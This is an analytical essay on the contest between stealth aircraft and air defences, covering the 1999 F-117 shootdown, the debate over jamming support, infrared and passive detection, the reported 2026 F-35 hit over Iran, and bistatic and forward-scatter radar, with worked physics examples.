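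The Central Intelligence Agency predicted in 1985 that Soviet designers would respond with VHF and UHF radars and better signal processing. By 2016, Pietrucha writes, Russia and China had built half a dozen new VHF radars and fielded a dozen more in the UHF band and the neighbouring L-band, whose wavelengths are 15 to 30 centimetres. Many of the new radars measure height, and crews can pack up and move some of them within minutes. Digital processing removes much of the clutter that used to hide weak echoes at these wavelengths. It cannot change the ratio of wavelength to antenna size, which limits how precisely a radar measures direction, but a network can partly compensate. Two metre-wave radars 50 kilometres apart, each accurate in range, can locate an aircraft where their range arcs cross.

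A network can also combine wavebands. The Russian Nebo-M, unveiled in 2012, has a VHF radar, an L-band radar and an X-band radar, whose wavelength is about 3 centimetres. The two longer-wavelength radars find the aircraft and direct the X-band radar to it. If the X-band radar searches only a hundredth of its usual area, it can spend a hundred times as long on each spot. If it also adds up the echoes perfectly, its range grows by a factor of about 3.2, the fourth root of a hundred. That recovers a good part of the 5.6-fold loss of range from cutting RCS a thousandfold.

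Some missiles can use a coarser track because they carry their own radar seeker for the final approach. But a seeker has a small antenna and must use short waves, against which shaping works well. A seeker that could detect a target of 1 square metre at 15 kilometres would detect one of 0.001 square metres at 2.7 kilometres. A metre-wave track with an error of 2 kilometres would therefore only just bring the missile close enough. At a closing speed of 1,200 metres per second, the missile would have about two seconds to correct its course.

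### The night of 27 March 1999

The Serbian battery had none of these newer systems. On the fourth night of Operation Allied Force, NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an SA-3 missile battery near Belgrade shot down an F-117 returning from a strike (The Aviationist, *25 Years Ago Today*, 2024). (CSBA's report misdates the event, and McLaughlin's *Hostile Airspace*, a US Air Force history sheet, puts it on the third night.) The SA-3, a Soviet missile of the 1960s, had no seeker, so a ground radar had to track the target while the crew steered the missile by radio command.

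The most detailed reconstruction is Nakamura (2024), *NATOによるユーゴスラビア空爆から25年* ("25 years since NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia"), a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. It draws on talks by the pilot, Dale Zelko, and the battery's commander, Zoltán Dani. Dani organised his unit to survive. He allowed its fire-control radar to transmit only twice, for no more than 20 seconds in all, before the unit moved, whether or not it had fired. To move faster, he halved the number of launchers and missiles and drilled the crews until they could set up in 90 minutes instead of 150. The crews prepared 12 spare positions and left decoys behind when they moved. By Dani's account, NATO aircraft fired 23 radar-homing missiles at the unit during the war and did almost no damage.

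He also had good warning. Observers near Aviano, the Italian base from which the F-117s flew, reported take-offs, and NATO aircrews often spoke over unencrypted radio. The routes were predictable too. *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002) reports that the F-117s had flown roughly the same routes four nights in a row because NATO's commander had forbidden flights over Bosnia.

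Serbian accounts put the P-18's first useful detection at between 23 and 25 kilometres. The width of the beam mattered much less at that range, because an 11-degree beam is 20 kilometres across at a distance of 100 kilometres but under 5 at 24. The crew still had to search that space with a much narrower fire-control beam, and an aircraft flying directly towards them at 250 metres per second would have been overhead in about a minute and a half. Their first two attempts to lock on failed. Dani believed that no jammers or radar-hunting aircraft were nearby, so he broke his own rule and ordered a third. It succeeded, and the operators fired two missiles, five seconds apart, at a range of about 13 kilometres.

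Zelko had no electronic warning. Nakamura writes that the F-117 retracted its antennas during an attack to keep its RCS low, which disabled its radio and radar warning receiver. Zelko recalls in a museum lecture (*The Unthinkable, the Unimaginable Happened*) that he saw the missiles rise through a cloud layer. One passed just above him and shook the aircraft, and the other brought it down. He ejected, and a rescue team reached him before dawn.

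For years the best-known explanation was a secret modification. Dani told reporters that his men had used "a little innovation" on their old equipment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Serbian commander used 'innovation' to down stealth fighter*. He claimed that they had replaced four capacitors in the P-18 to lengthen its waves. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Zoltán Dani*, he later admitted that there had been no such change and called the story a "marketing trick". The P-18 did not need the change, because at 140 megahertz, one of its standard frequencies, its waves are already 2.1 metres long. According to the same entry, most NATO warning receivers did not cover so low a frequency, so the crew could leave the radar on almost constantly.

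It is less clear why the fire-control radar, with its short waves, could lock on. Nakamura credits luck, because the third attempt came as the F-117's bomb-bay doors opened, exposing a cavity full of corners. But Zelko says that he had already bombed his target and turned north-west, and that the missiles came about a minute and a half later. Lambeth reports another possible cause from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, which said that even a standard turn could raise the F-117's RCS a hundredfold or more. Under the fourth-root law, that would more than triple the range at which radar could detect it. The turn fits the pilot's account better than the doors do, but the Air Force has never published its own findings.

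### Whether a jammer was there

The sources disagree about whether the F-117s had an escort. Zelko says that NATO cancelled every other strike package that night because of bad weather and that only eight F-117s went in. Nakamura infers that the jamming and radar-hunting aircraft that normally went with them did not fly either. Lambeth, citing press reports, says that an EA-6B Prowler, the standard American jamming aircraft, was in the air but was 80 to 100 miles away and poorly aligned with the radar. He adds that commanders had recalled the F-16CJs, fighters armed with radar-homing missiles, before the shootdown. Zelko also mentions four F-16CJs that were airborne that night and switched to coordinating his rescue.

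*Electronic Warfare* (Bolkcom, 2001), a US Congressional Research Service report, gives a third version. It cites a Marine Corps general's testimony that every stealth mission of the war had dedicated Prowler support. It also cites reports that the lost F-117 did not have proper support.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A Prowler 90 miles away could be listed as dedicated support in a flight schedule and still do very little, because jamming power falls with the square of the distance. A radar receives a ninth as much jamming power from an aircraft at 150 kilometres as from the same aircraft at 50, and even less if the jammer's beam points elsewhere. Zelko's F-117 was only 13 kilometres from the radar, and none of the accounts describes jamming that could have hidden it.

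### Does stealth still need jammers?

Before 1999 the US Air Force was coming to see stealth as a replacement for jamming, a view Bolkcom calls "Stealth vs EW" (electronic warfare). Its supporters argued that a jammer near a stealth aircraft did harm, because defenders who detected its signal would know an attack was coming. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, expected "a lot less need for a standoff jammer". In 1998 the service retired the EF-111, its only radar-jamming aircraft, and afterwards relied on Navy and Marine Corps Prowlers.

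The 1991 war gave some support to the rival view, "Stealth and EW". Bolkcom describes a trick in which the attackers switched on jammers seven minutes before an F-117 attack. Iraqi gunners opened fire but had to stop about five minutes later because their guns overheated, and the F-117s arrived during the lull. Jamming that alerts defenders to an attack can therefore still help if the attackers choose when to start it.

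Planners in Operation Allied Force acted on this view, sending Prowlers with B-2s as well as F-117s, but there were too few Prowlers to meet demand. At the peak, 10.5 of the 19 Prowler squadrons were deployed abroad. The Marine Corps flew each of its Prowlers an average of 95 hours a month, when the planned rate for sustained operations was 36. The Pentagon had to suspend patrols over northern Iraq to free a squadron, and commanders scheduled strikes over Yugoslavia around the availability of jammers. So stealth had not ended the dependence on support aircraft that made the old contest so expensive, although most of the aircraft that needed protection were not stealthy.

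Lambeth concluded that the Air Force had neglected electronic warfare and needed to rebuild it. He blamed the F-117's loss on several procedural errors rather than on a flaw in stealth itself, and he expected the next stealth fighters, the F-22 and F-35, to shrink by 95 percent or more the zones in which radar-guided missiles could engage them. Bolkcom reports that General Richard Hawley, who then led the Air Force's combat command, also blamed secrecy, which had kept F-117s out of large exercises and left crews of other aircraft with little practice in working with them.

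Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel who had flown as an electronic warfare officer, goes further. He argues that stealth aircraft without support can't survive at medium altitude against modern, networked defences. In his view it no longer matters much that an early-warning radar cannot guide a missile, because it can hand the aircraft over to a radar or a fighter that can. He also points out that successive cuts in RCS bring diminishing returns in kilometres. In his example, a Russian Vostok-E radar detects a target of 10 square metres at 400 nautical miles and one of 1 square metre at 230. By the fourth-root law, the next tenfold cut would remove only about another 100. (His figures use the same RCS at every wavelength. For a stealthy aircraft seen by a VHF radar like the Vostok-E, that is too kind to the aircraft.)

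Two retired Air Force officers, Barrett and Carpenter (2017), make the fullest case for the other side in *Survivability in the Digital Age*, a study for the Mitchell Institute, part of the Air Force Association. They stress that stealth needs to break only one step of an attack, because the defender has to complete them all. In their example, the defender has a 90 percent chance of detecting an aircraft, 90 percent of tracking it, 75 percent of getting a missile into position and 75 percent of the fuse working, which gives about a 45 percent chance of a kill overall. If stealth cuts only the chance of tracking, to 20 percent, the chance of a kill falls to 10 percent.

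That 10 percent applies to a single attempt. An aircraft that passes five such batteries, each with an independent 10 percent chance, has a 41 percent chance of being hit. The 20 percent for tracking is also an assumption, and a low-frequency radar can raise it by giving the fire-control radar an area to search. The example shows how much depends on the hand-over from one radar to the next, but not whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage there.

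Barrett and Carpenter accept that low-frequency radars are a growing problem, particularly for the F-22 and F-35, which have tail fins and were designed mainly to evade radars with shorter wavelengths. They favour "broadband" stealth, which keeps RCS low over a wide range of frequencies and suits large aircraft without tails, such as the B-2 and its successor, the B-21. They also write that stealth works best alongside jamming, which can sometimes improve it tenfold. Pietrucha agrees that a lower RCS is always worth something. Both sides therefore want both stealth and jamming, and they differ mainly over which has been underfunded. Each has a professional stake in the answer, since Carpenter flew F-117s in 1999 and directed stealth operations from NATO's air operations centre, while Pietrucha trained for the suppression missions he wants to revive.

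On the narrower question of jammers, the evidence favours Pietrucha's view that stealth aircraft should not fly without them. The 1999 loss is only one case, but the burn-through arithmetic also supports him, because it takes unusually little jamming power to protect a stealth aircraft.

### What the advantage cost

One test of a way out of the jamming contest is whether it costs more to counter than to adopt. In 1991 the Air Force told Congress that stealth paid for itself, even before counting what defenders would have to spend in response. A chart that Bolkcom reproduces puts the cost of buying a conventional strike package and running it for 20 years at $6.5 billion, compared with $5.5 billion for a package with guided bombs and $1.5 billion for one with F-117s. GAO had already found that the underlying comparison relied on atypical raids, and the F-117 package included no jammers. Adding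 four Prowlers at $90 million each, the top of Bolkcom's price range, would cost $360 million before running costs, which would still leave the F-117 package the cheapest.

Those savings depended on having enough stealth aircraft. In 1991 the Air Force had 55 F-117s and 3,926 conventional fighters and attack aircraft, by Pietrucha's count. It later bought only 21 of a planned 132 B-2s and ended up with 187 operational F-22s, down from an initial plan for 750. The end of the Cold War had much to do with both cuts, but so did cost, and the cuts in turn raised the cost of each aircraft by spreading development costs over a smaller fleet. *RF Stealth (or Low Observable) and Counter-RF Stealth Technologies* (Cadirci, 2009), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists this effect among the drawbacks of stealth, along with the climate-controlled shelters that the B-2 needs for maintenance.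 A small fleet is also more vulnerable to individual losses, since losing a single B-2 removes nearly 5 percent of the force.

Defenders have also spent heavily, though Russia and China do not publish what they have paid for counter-stealth radars. According to Barrett and Carpenter, two early-warning aircraft could cover a 1,000-mile border against a target with a radar cross-section of 1 square metre. A cross-section of 0.001 square metres would require about ten, and the US Air Force owned only 31.

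A defender has little reason to spend that much if a cheaper response is good enough. Dani's battery used a radar and a missile that Yugoslavia already owned, and relied on strict drill, good intelligence and an opponent who kept to the same routes. It changed procedure rather than architecture, which cost almost nothing compared with a stealth aircraft.

But it did not restore Yugoslavia's air defences. By Lambeth's count, they fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles in 78 days, most without radar guidance, and shot down two piloted aircraft and lightly damaged another F-117. Keeping the radars switched off protected the missile batteries but made them much less dangerous. To threaten stealth aircraft night after night, defenders have needed new radars in several wavebands, faster missiles and networks to connect them, which Russia and China have been building for decades. So stealth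 passes the cost test against a defender who wants to close its airspace, but not against one who is content with an occasional, well-publicised success.

### How long it lasted

The battery near Belgrade shot down the first F-117 lost to enemy fire fifteen years and five months after the type entered service. Counted from the aircraft's first hard test, over Iraq in January 1991, the interval was eight years and two months. F-117s had first dropped bombs in Panama in 1989, but against defences that Bolkcom does not consider a serious threat. German forces, by comparison, took about seven months to find a useful reply to the British H2S radar.

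The loss of one stealth aircraft in a long campaign did little to restore the defender's position, so networked, multi-band radar is the better candidate for the first useful reply to stealth. The Nebo-M, a radar of this type, was unveiled in 2012, 21 years after the Gulf War, but the conflicts of 2025 and 2026 have provided little evidence of how well such radars work in combat. No well-documented case from those years shows a low-frequency radar leading a missile to a stealth aircraft, and the damage to an F-35 in 2026 is relevant to passive sensors, which do not transmit.

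Those years also do not show that low-frequency radars have failed. In June 2025 seven American B-2s bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which operated several low-frequency radars. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that Iran's missile batteries did not appear to have detected the bombers. By then Israeli aircraft had been attacking Iran's air defences for nine days, and American fighters flew ahead of the B-2s to suppress what was left. The raid therefore gives little evidence of how the radars would have performed intact, or how the B-2s would have fared alone.

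The result of the duration test therefore depends on which advantage is measured. Stealth has made radar-guided missiles much less effective for more than three decades since the Gulf War, and no defender has publicly demonstrated a dependable counter. But it let aircraft do without jammers and escorts only until 1999 at the latest.

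## Sensors that do not transmit: infrared detection and locating emitters

Zoltán Dani's crew had to limit their radar's transmissions because the signal gave away their position. A passive sensor transmits no signal and detects energy that the target emits or reflects, so its crew can watch the sky all night from one place.

Much of an attacking aircraft's protection doesn't work against an infrared tracker. *F-35 Hit Over Iran?*, a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, explains that a radar warning receiver reacts to incoming radar beams, so it doesn't detect the tracker. Missiles that home on radar transmissions have nothing to follow, and a deceptive jammer has no pulse to copy. A low radar cross section doesn't help either, because the sensor doesn't use radar echoes.

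In exchange, the defender depends on whatever the aircraft gives off. The aircraft always gives off heat, but its crew can choose whether to transmit.

### Heat, and the air in between

An infrared search and track system is a heat-sensitive camera that scans the sky and follows warm spots that move like aircraft. *First F-35 Hit by Iran Due to Passive Detection* (Pandey, 2026), written by a retired Indian Air Force officer, describes ground-based versions that scan the horizon or a chosen sector with arrays of infrared detectors and process the images to calculate a target's coordinates.

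The hottest parts of a jet are the turbine and the nozzle, followed by the exhaust gas. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an ideal emitter at 900 kelvin (about 630 °C) radiates roughly 37 kilowatts per square metre. The aircraft's skin is much cooler but much larger, and it is always warmer than the surrounding air because the aircraft compresses and heats the air as it flies. At 10 kilometres, where the air is about minus 50 °C, flying at Mach 0.9 warms the skin by some 33 degrees and flying at Mach 1.6 by about 100. At Mach 0.9, the skin radiates around 240 watts per square metre. A sensor behind the aircraft can see into the nozzle, but the detection range is usually much shorter from the front, where the airframe hides the hottest metal and leaves mainly the skin and part of the exhaust plume visible.

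Heat makes only a one-way trip to the sensor. If a target radiates with intensity *I* towards a sensor at range *R*, the energy arriving on each unit of the sensor's area is

*E* = *I* e^(−α*R*) / *R*²

where α measures how quickly the air absorbs and scatters the radiation. Suppose a sensor can just detect an aircraft at 15 kilometres in clear, dry air, with α equal to 0.1 per kilometre. In humid haze that triples α, the range drops to about 8.7 kilometres. A thick cloud can block nearly all the radiation within a couple of hundred metres, and then the sensor detects nothing behind it. According to Pandey, some ground-based systems take readings from weather instruments and adjust their detection thresholds for moisture, dust and cloud.

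Most of the atmosphere's water vapour lies in the lowest few kilometres, so a fighter's infrared sensor at high altitude looks through far clearer air than one on the ground and can often detect other aircraft at several tens of kilometres. A ground sensor has the most trouble near the horizon, where the path through damp air is longest, and warm terrain and clouds clutter the image. An aircraft overhead stands out against the cold sky but may be too high to detect.

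### Direction without distance

A camera measures direction precisely. A pixel that covers 0.2 milliradians spans 3 metres at a range of 15 kilometres, which is far finer than a metre-wave radar can manage. But a camera receives no echo to time, and brightness is a poor guide to distance. Even in perfectly clear air, an engine 10 kilometres away looks as bright as one four times as powerful at 20 kilometres.

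The crew can measure the distance with a laser, but this transmits a beam that the aircraft might detect. They can also combine two cameras. If the cameras are 5 kilometres apart and each is accurate to 0.2 milliradians, their lines of sight fix an aircraft 15 kilometres away to within about 20 metres. Locating several aircraft at once is harder, because two sensors that measure only compass bearings to three aircraft produce nine crossing points, six of them false. A third sensor, or a measurement of each target's angle above the horizon, eliminates most of the false ones.

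A heat-seeking missile avoids much of the problem because it steers itself towards the heat source. The crew need an accurate direction but only a rough idea of whether the target is within range, so a single truck with a camera and a few missiles can be a complete short-range air defence weapon.

### Locating an aircraft by its transmissions

Radio signals carry much further than heat and pass through cloud, so an aircraft that uses its radar, radio or jammer can reveal itself to receivers well beyond infrared range. The older way to locate it is to take bearings from separate receivers and find where they cross. Suppose two receivers 20 kilometres apart take bearings on an aircraft 50 kilometres away, straight out from the midpoint between them. If each bearing is wrong by one degree, the crossing point may be off by less than a kilometre to the side but about 5 kilometres in range, because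 the two lines meet at a shallow angle.

Comparing arrival times is more precise. Take three stations on an east-west line, with the second 36 kilometres east of the middle one and the third 34 kilometres west of it. A pulse from an aircraft reaches the middle station first, the eastern one 13.3 microseconds later and the western one 46.7 microseconds later. Radio waves travel 0.3 kilometres per microsecond, so the aircraft is 4 kilometres further from the eastern station than from the middle one, and 14 kilometres further from the western. Nobody knows when the pulse left, so the distance *r* to the middle station is unknown. If the aircraft is *x* kilometres east and *y* kilometres north of that station, and its height is ignored, then

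*r*² = *x*² + *y*²

(*r* + 4)² = (*x* − 36)² + *y*²

(*r* + 14)² = (*x* + 34)² + *y*²

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others gives *r* = 160 − 9*x* and 7*r* = 17*x* + 240. The solution is *x* = 11 and *r* = 61, and the first equation then gives *y* = 60. The aircraft is 11 kilometres east and 60 kilometres north of the middle station.

The equations also allow a mirror-image position 60 kilometres to the south, which a rough bearing rules out. Finding the height requires a fourth station. The stations need closely matched clocks, a data link and a way of recognising the same pulse in all their recordings. An error of a tenth of a microsecond in either time difference shifts the calculated position by 110 to 130 metres. That is precise enough to point a missile's seeker or an infrared camera towards the emitter.

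A noise jammer offers little protection against passive location, because the receiving stations can compare their recordings of the noise to locate the jammer. Jamming, the attacker's main tool in the older contest, then helps the defender. Attackers can locate ground radars in the same way. Clark and Gunzinger report that the US Navy was developing tactics for its EA-18G Growler jamming aircraft to locate hostile transmitters passively, alone or networked with other aircraft.

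### The F-35 hit over Iran

The better-known recent case involves infrared sensors. On 19 March 2026, in the third week of American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, an American F-35A made an emergency landing at a base in the region after a combat mission over the country. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed the landing and said the pilot was in stable condition and an investigation had begun (Wei and Choi, *Iran detected and damaged a US F-35 stealth jet in combat*, South China Morning Post). Central Command did not say what had happened to the aircraft.

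Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "severely damaged" a U.S. F-35 at about 2:50 a.m. local time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF F-35 Lands After Taking Fire Over Iran; Pilot Stable* (2026). They also released a video of a missile hitting a jet. The magazine later reported the pilot's shrapnel wounds in *USAF Pilot Suffered Shrapnel Wounds after F-35 Hit Over Iran*. Larson (2026) notes in *F-35 Under Fire* that the magazine's sources, people familiar with the matter, attributed the damage to ground fire. He also cautions that Iran had made many false claims earlier in the war, including some about downed American fighters.

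The suspicion of a passive infrared weapon rests on circumstantial evidence. Larson writes that the Iranian video appears to come from an infrared camera. The military news site Sandboxx (2026) points out that the jet in the video does not manoeuvre or release countermeasures, which is consistent with the pilot having no warning. The jet's survival also suggests a small warhead, since Sandboxx expects that the 330 to 440 pound warheads on Iran's long-range, radar-guided missiles would have destroyed it.

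Sandboxx's leading candidate is the Majid, a truck-mounted system that finds its targets with cameras instead of radar. Its infrared-guided missile carries a warhead of roughly 30 pounds and can reach aircraft about 8 kilometres away and nearly 20,000 feet up. The shoulder-fired Misagh-3, which has a range of 5 kilometres and a 3.3-pound warhead, is another possibility if the F-35 was below about 13,000 feet.

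The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had already used passive infrared systems in 2025 to shoot down around half a dozen American MQ-9 drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Those losses showed that the equipment worked, but they were weak evidence of its chances against a fast jet, because the MQ-9 is slow and has no radar stealth. NDTV reports that Houthi missiles had also forced F-35s to take evasive action.

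None of this establishes how the Iranians found the F-35. The infrared video shows that somebody was filming the jet, but the crew could have used a radar to work out where to point the camera. According to Pandey, the Majid's cameras detect targets out to 15 kilometres, but a crew can also connect it to a Kashef-99 radar, which extends the tracking range to as much as 30 kilometres. His title gives passive detection as the cause, but he acknowledges in the article that the evidence is incomplete and that Central Command had not named the weapon.

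The lack of warning is also puzzling. The F-35 has six infrared cameras that cover every direction and should detect a missile launch. Sandboxx suggests that the pilot might have had a second or less to react. A missile at Mach 2 takes about six seconds to cover 4 kilometres, so a warning that short implies that the missile was fired from very close or detected late. 19FortyFive, a defence website, raised the possibility that the cameras failed to trigger an alarm. The Air Force has not published the aircraft's altitude or what its sensors recorded.

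### What officials have said since

The first official attribution came in September, in the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a report to Congress that lists equipment losses. Lin (2026), in *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損* ("Pentagon confirms US F-35 stealth fighter damaged by enemy fire over Iran"), writes that the inspector general attributed the damage to "enemy fire" without naming Iran. Iranian state television presented this as an admission that Iran had struck the jet, in Press TV's *Pentagon finally admits Iran struck US F-35 fighter jet* (2026). Iran is the obvious culprit, but the wording matters because Kuwaiti aircraft had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es earlier in the same month.

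The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026, updated 5 October) does name Iranian ground fire, but it relies on a 19 March news article for this, so it adds no independent confirmation.

A claim that the F-35 was shot down also circulated in September. Li (2026), in *史上頭一次五代機被擊落?* ("First fifth-generation fighter ever shot down?"), reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which prices government programmes for Congress, listed an F-35 among the war's equipment losses, at $120 million. A Chinese military column took this as proof of a shootdown. But the same table lists an A-10, an old attack aircraft no longer in production, at the same price, because that is what a replacement would cost. The F-35 entry doesn't contradict Central Command's statement that the aircraft landed safely, since it may mean that the aircraft is not worth repairing.

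By October 2026, there was good evidence that enemy fire had hit an F-35, and it was plausible but unconfirmed that a passive infrared system had guided the shot. One hit is hard to interpret as a measure of the danger. TWZ's *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* counts more than 13,000 American sorties in the first 39 days, with 39 aircraft lost, most of them drones, and 10 damaged. It is not clear how many of those sorties took an F-35 within reach of a weapon like the Majid. In September, Air Force officials still described the fighter as survivable, though most of their examples concerned maintenance and fast turnaround between flights (Ceder, 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*).

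### How aircraft can reply

Emission control, the practice of transmitting as little as possible, directly counters receivers that locate transmitters. A modern fighter loses more by staying silent than the F-117 did over Iraq, because much of its value comes from sharing what its sensors detect. Crews can reduce this loss by relying on radar data from an aircraft further back, which they can receive without replying, or by using radars and data links with a low probability of intercept. They can also send decoys that transmit false signals, but none of these measures hides the aircraft's heat from infrared sensors.

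Designers can reduce the heat but not remove it. Mixing cool air into the exhaust lowers its temperature, and a nozzle on top of the wing, as on the B-2, is hidden from below. Cooling the visible metal from 900 to 700 kelvin cuts its radiation by almost two thirds. Detection range falls by less. In the earlier example of a sensor that detects an aircraft at 15 kilometres in clear air, even a tenfold cut in the aircraft's total heat still leaves a range of about 7 kilometres. Each cut also adds weight or reduces thrust, and the aircraft's skin stays warm whatever designers do to the engine.

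Flares and lasers defend an aircraft after a missile has been launched. Early heat-seeking missiles followed the brightest source, so a flare that burned hotter than the engine drew them away. Engineers responded with seekers that compare two infrared bands, and later with seekers that form an image and can reject a flare by its shape or movement. The Majid's missile has an imaging seeker, according to Pandey. A newer defence uses a turret on the aircraft to aim a laser at the approaching missile, either to overload its seeker or to feed it false steering signals. Both flares and lasers depend on detecting the missile in time, so the apparent lack of warning in March is more worrying than the hit itself. Neither is much use against the camera on the ground, because the pilot doesn't know where it is.

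The simplest way to counter the Majid is to stay out of its range. An aircraft at 30,000 feet is more than 9 kilometres up, beyond the missile's 8-kilometre reach even when it passes directly overhead. Longer-range weapons also let crews attack without flying over the defences. American crews seem to have flown closer to the defences as the war went on. 19FortyFive links the greater danger from the Majid to a shift towards shorter-range weapons such as JDAM guided bombs and Maverick missiles, and NDTV reports that aircraft were flying deeper into Iran, where mobile launchers were hard to find. A JDAM released from high altitude can glide well beyond 8 kilometres, but that protects the crew only from launchers whose positions they know.

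Long-range weapons are expensive, and stocks run down. According to the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion by 29 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions of all kinds, interceptors included. Fortune's *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites expert estimates that rebuilding stocks of advanced missiles will take about three years.

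### A contest in another band

Switching from radar to infrared passes the first test of an exit from the jamming contest more clearly for a defender than stealth did for the attacker. Radar jammers, radar-homing missiles, radar warning receivers and stealth shaping lose nearly all their value against an infrared camera. The cost comparison also looks good for the defender, since a missile weighing about 75 kilograms can disable a fighter worth more than $100 million.

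The test of architecture gives the opposite result. An air force that already owns guided weapons can counter short-range infrared missiles by flying higher, which changes its procedures but doesn't require a new kind of aircraft. Flying higher sacrifices some accuracy, makes small or moving targets harder to find, and makes cloud more of an obstacle. F-117 crews relied partly on height for the same reason in 1991.

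Short range also limits what the defender gains. A missile with a range of 8 kilometres can reach an aircraft flying at 5 kilometres only within a ground radius of 6.2 kilometres. Covering all of Iran at that height would take more than 13,000 launchers, even if their circles could fit together without overlap. Mobile launchers can protect important sites and ambush aircraft on predictable routes, but they can't close a country's airspace.

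Infrared sensing therefore moves the contest to another band instead of ending it. Seekers, flares, better seekers and lasers have followed one another there for decades, as radars and jammers have. Emitter location has a more lasting effect, because no cheap device cancels it and the opponent has to keep giving up radar coverage and communication to avoid it. But it works only against aircraft that transmit. A crew that keeps radio silence and flies high above thick cloud can avoid both kinds of passive sensor on the ground. To find that aircraft, the defender needs radio waves from another source, such as a distant transmitter or a television station.

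## Multistatic and passive radar: separating the transmitter from the receiver

A bistatic radar has one transmitter and one receiver far apart, and a multistatic radar has several of either. If the transmitters belong to somebody else, such as a television broadcaster, engineers call the system a passive radar. Like an ordinary radar, a passive radar detects echoes, so it works through cloud and against an aircraft that keeps its radios silent. But its receiver gives off no signal, so a missile has nothing to follow and a jammer's crew don't know where to point their antenna.

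### Ellipses instead of circles

A monostatic radar's echo delay places the target on a circle around the radar. In a bistatic radar, the signal travels a distance *R*T from the transmitter to the target and *R*R from the target to the receiver. The receiver also picks up the transmission directly, across a baseline of length *L*. If the echo arrives a time Δ*t* after the direct signal, and *c* is the speed of light, the total path *D* is

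*D* = *R*T + *R*R = *L* + *c*Δ*t*

All points with the same total path lie on an ellipse, with the transmitter and the receiver at its two foci. Suppose the baseline is 50 kilometres and the echo arrives 100 microseconds late, which makes the total path 80 kilometres. A bearing then picks out one point on the ellipse. If θ is the angle at the receiver between the transmitter and the target, trigonometry gives

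*R*R = (*D*² − *L*²) / (2(*D* − *L* cos θ))

An echo that arrives at right angles to the baseline therefore comes from a target 24 kilometres from the receiver.

Passive radar measures bearings only coarsely at broadcast wavelengths, so it usually relies on several transmitters, each of which adds an ellipse of possible target positions. Two ellipses that share a receiver cross at no more than two points, and a third ellipse normally shows which one is the target's position. Locating the target in three dimensions takes at least three transmitter-receiver pairs.

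The echo power follows from the monostatic formula, with the two distances kept apart:

*S* = *P G*T *G*R λ² σB / ((4π)³ *R*T² *R*R²)

Here *G*T and *G*R are the gains of the two antennas. The bistatic RCS, σB, depends on both the direction from which the wave reaches the target and the direction in which it leaves. The echo depends on the product of the two distances, so a receiver close to the flight path can make up for a distant transmitter. For example, a target 100 kilometres from the transmitter and 9 from the receiver returns as much power as a target with the same RCS 30 kilometres from an equivalent monostatic radar.

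### Where the reflected energy goes

Shaping redirects most of a radar wave instead of absorbing it. If the one-metre square plate from the earlier example is tilted back by 30 degrees, a radar in front of it with a wavelength of 10 centimetres measures an RCS of about 1 square metre. Most of the reflected energy leaves at 60 degrees from the direction of the radar, and a receiver there would measure about 940 square metres.

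*Bistatic & Multistatic Radar*, a lecture summary from the IEEE's Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society, states that shaping a target to reduce its monostatic RCS will not in general reduce its bistatic RCS. This rule makes detection with a single receiver sound easier than it is. The plate's strong reflection is only about 7 degrees wide, and designers of stealthy aircraft confine such reflections to a few directions, so most receivers will be outside all of them.

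A small separation between transmitter and receiver also gains the defender very little. As a rule of thumb, the bistatic RCS is then close to the monostatic RCS measured from halfway between the two directions. If the transmitter is 30 degrees to the left of an aircraft's nose and the receiver 30 degrees to the right, the halfway direction is the nose, where designers reduce RCS the most. The defender therefore needs wide angles between transmitter and receiver, and many such pairs.

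*Passive multistatic detection of maritime targets using opportunistic radars* (Sing, 2014), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated the effect of adding transmitter-receiver pairs. In the simulation, a warship transmits nothing and listens for merchant ships' navigation radar signals reflected off a stealthy frigate. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position for safety, so the warship knows where the transmitters are. Four merchant ships spaced evenly around the warship gave about 80 percent coverage of the surrounding area, and eight gave 95 percent. The worst error in locating the frigate was about 120 metres at a range of 20 kilometres, and with eight transmitters it fell to 20 metres at 6.4 kilometres. The frigate is easier to detect than a stealth aircraft, since shaping only reduced its median RCS to 200 square metres or less. The way coverage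 grows with the number of transmitters should carry over to aircraft, but the ranges won't.

### Forward scatter

Shaping fails completely in one direction, straight on from the transmitter through the aircraft. An aircraft that blocks a wave casts a shadow, and the shadow is really the sum of the original wave and a second wave that cancels it behind the aircraft. The second wave has the same strength and pattern as the one that would pass through a hole with the aircraft's outline. Absorbers don't help, because an aircraft that absorbed everything would still cast a shadow. For a silhouette of area *A*, the RCS in this direction is

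σ = 4π*A*²/λ²

A target with a silhouette of 10 square metres has a forward-scatter radar cross-section of about 5,000 square metres at a wavelength of 0.5 metres, which is more than a large bomber usually presents to an ordinary radar.

The difficulty is that the wave continues in a narrow beam, about 3 degrees wide horizontally for a silhouette 10 metres long and 1 metre high. Halfway along a 50-kilometre baseline, an aircraft's beam reaches the receiver only while the aircraft is within about 300 metres of the line. An aircraft crossing at right angles at 250 metres per second stays within that distance for about two and a half seconds.

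Range and speed information also disappear near the line. For a target exactly on it, the total path equals the baseline, so the echo arrives together with the direct signal. Even when the target is halfway along and a kilometre to one side, the path is only 40 metres longer and the echo arrives 0.13 microseconds after the direct signal. The echo's Doppler shift depends on how fast the total path is changing. At the moment the target crosses the line, the path is at its shortest and isn't changing, so the shift is zero.

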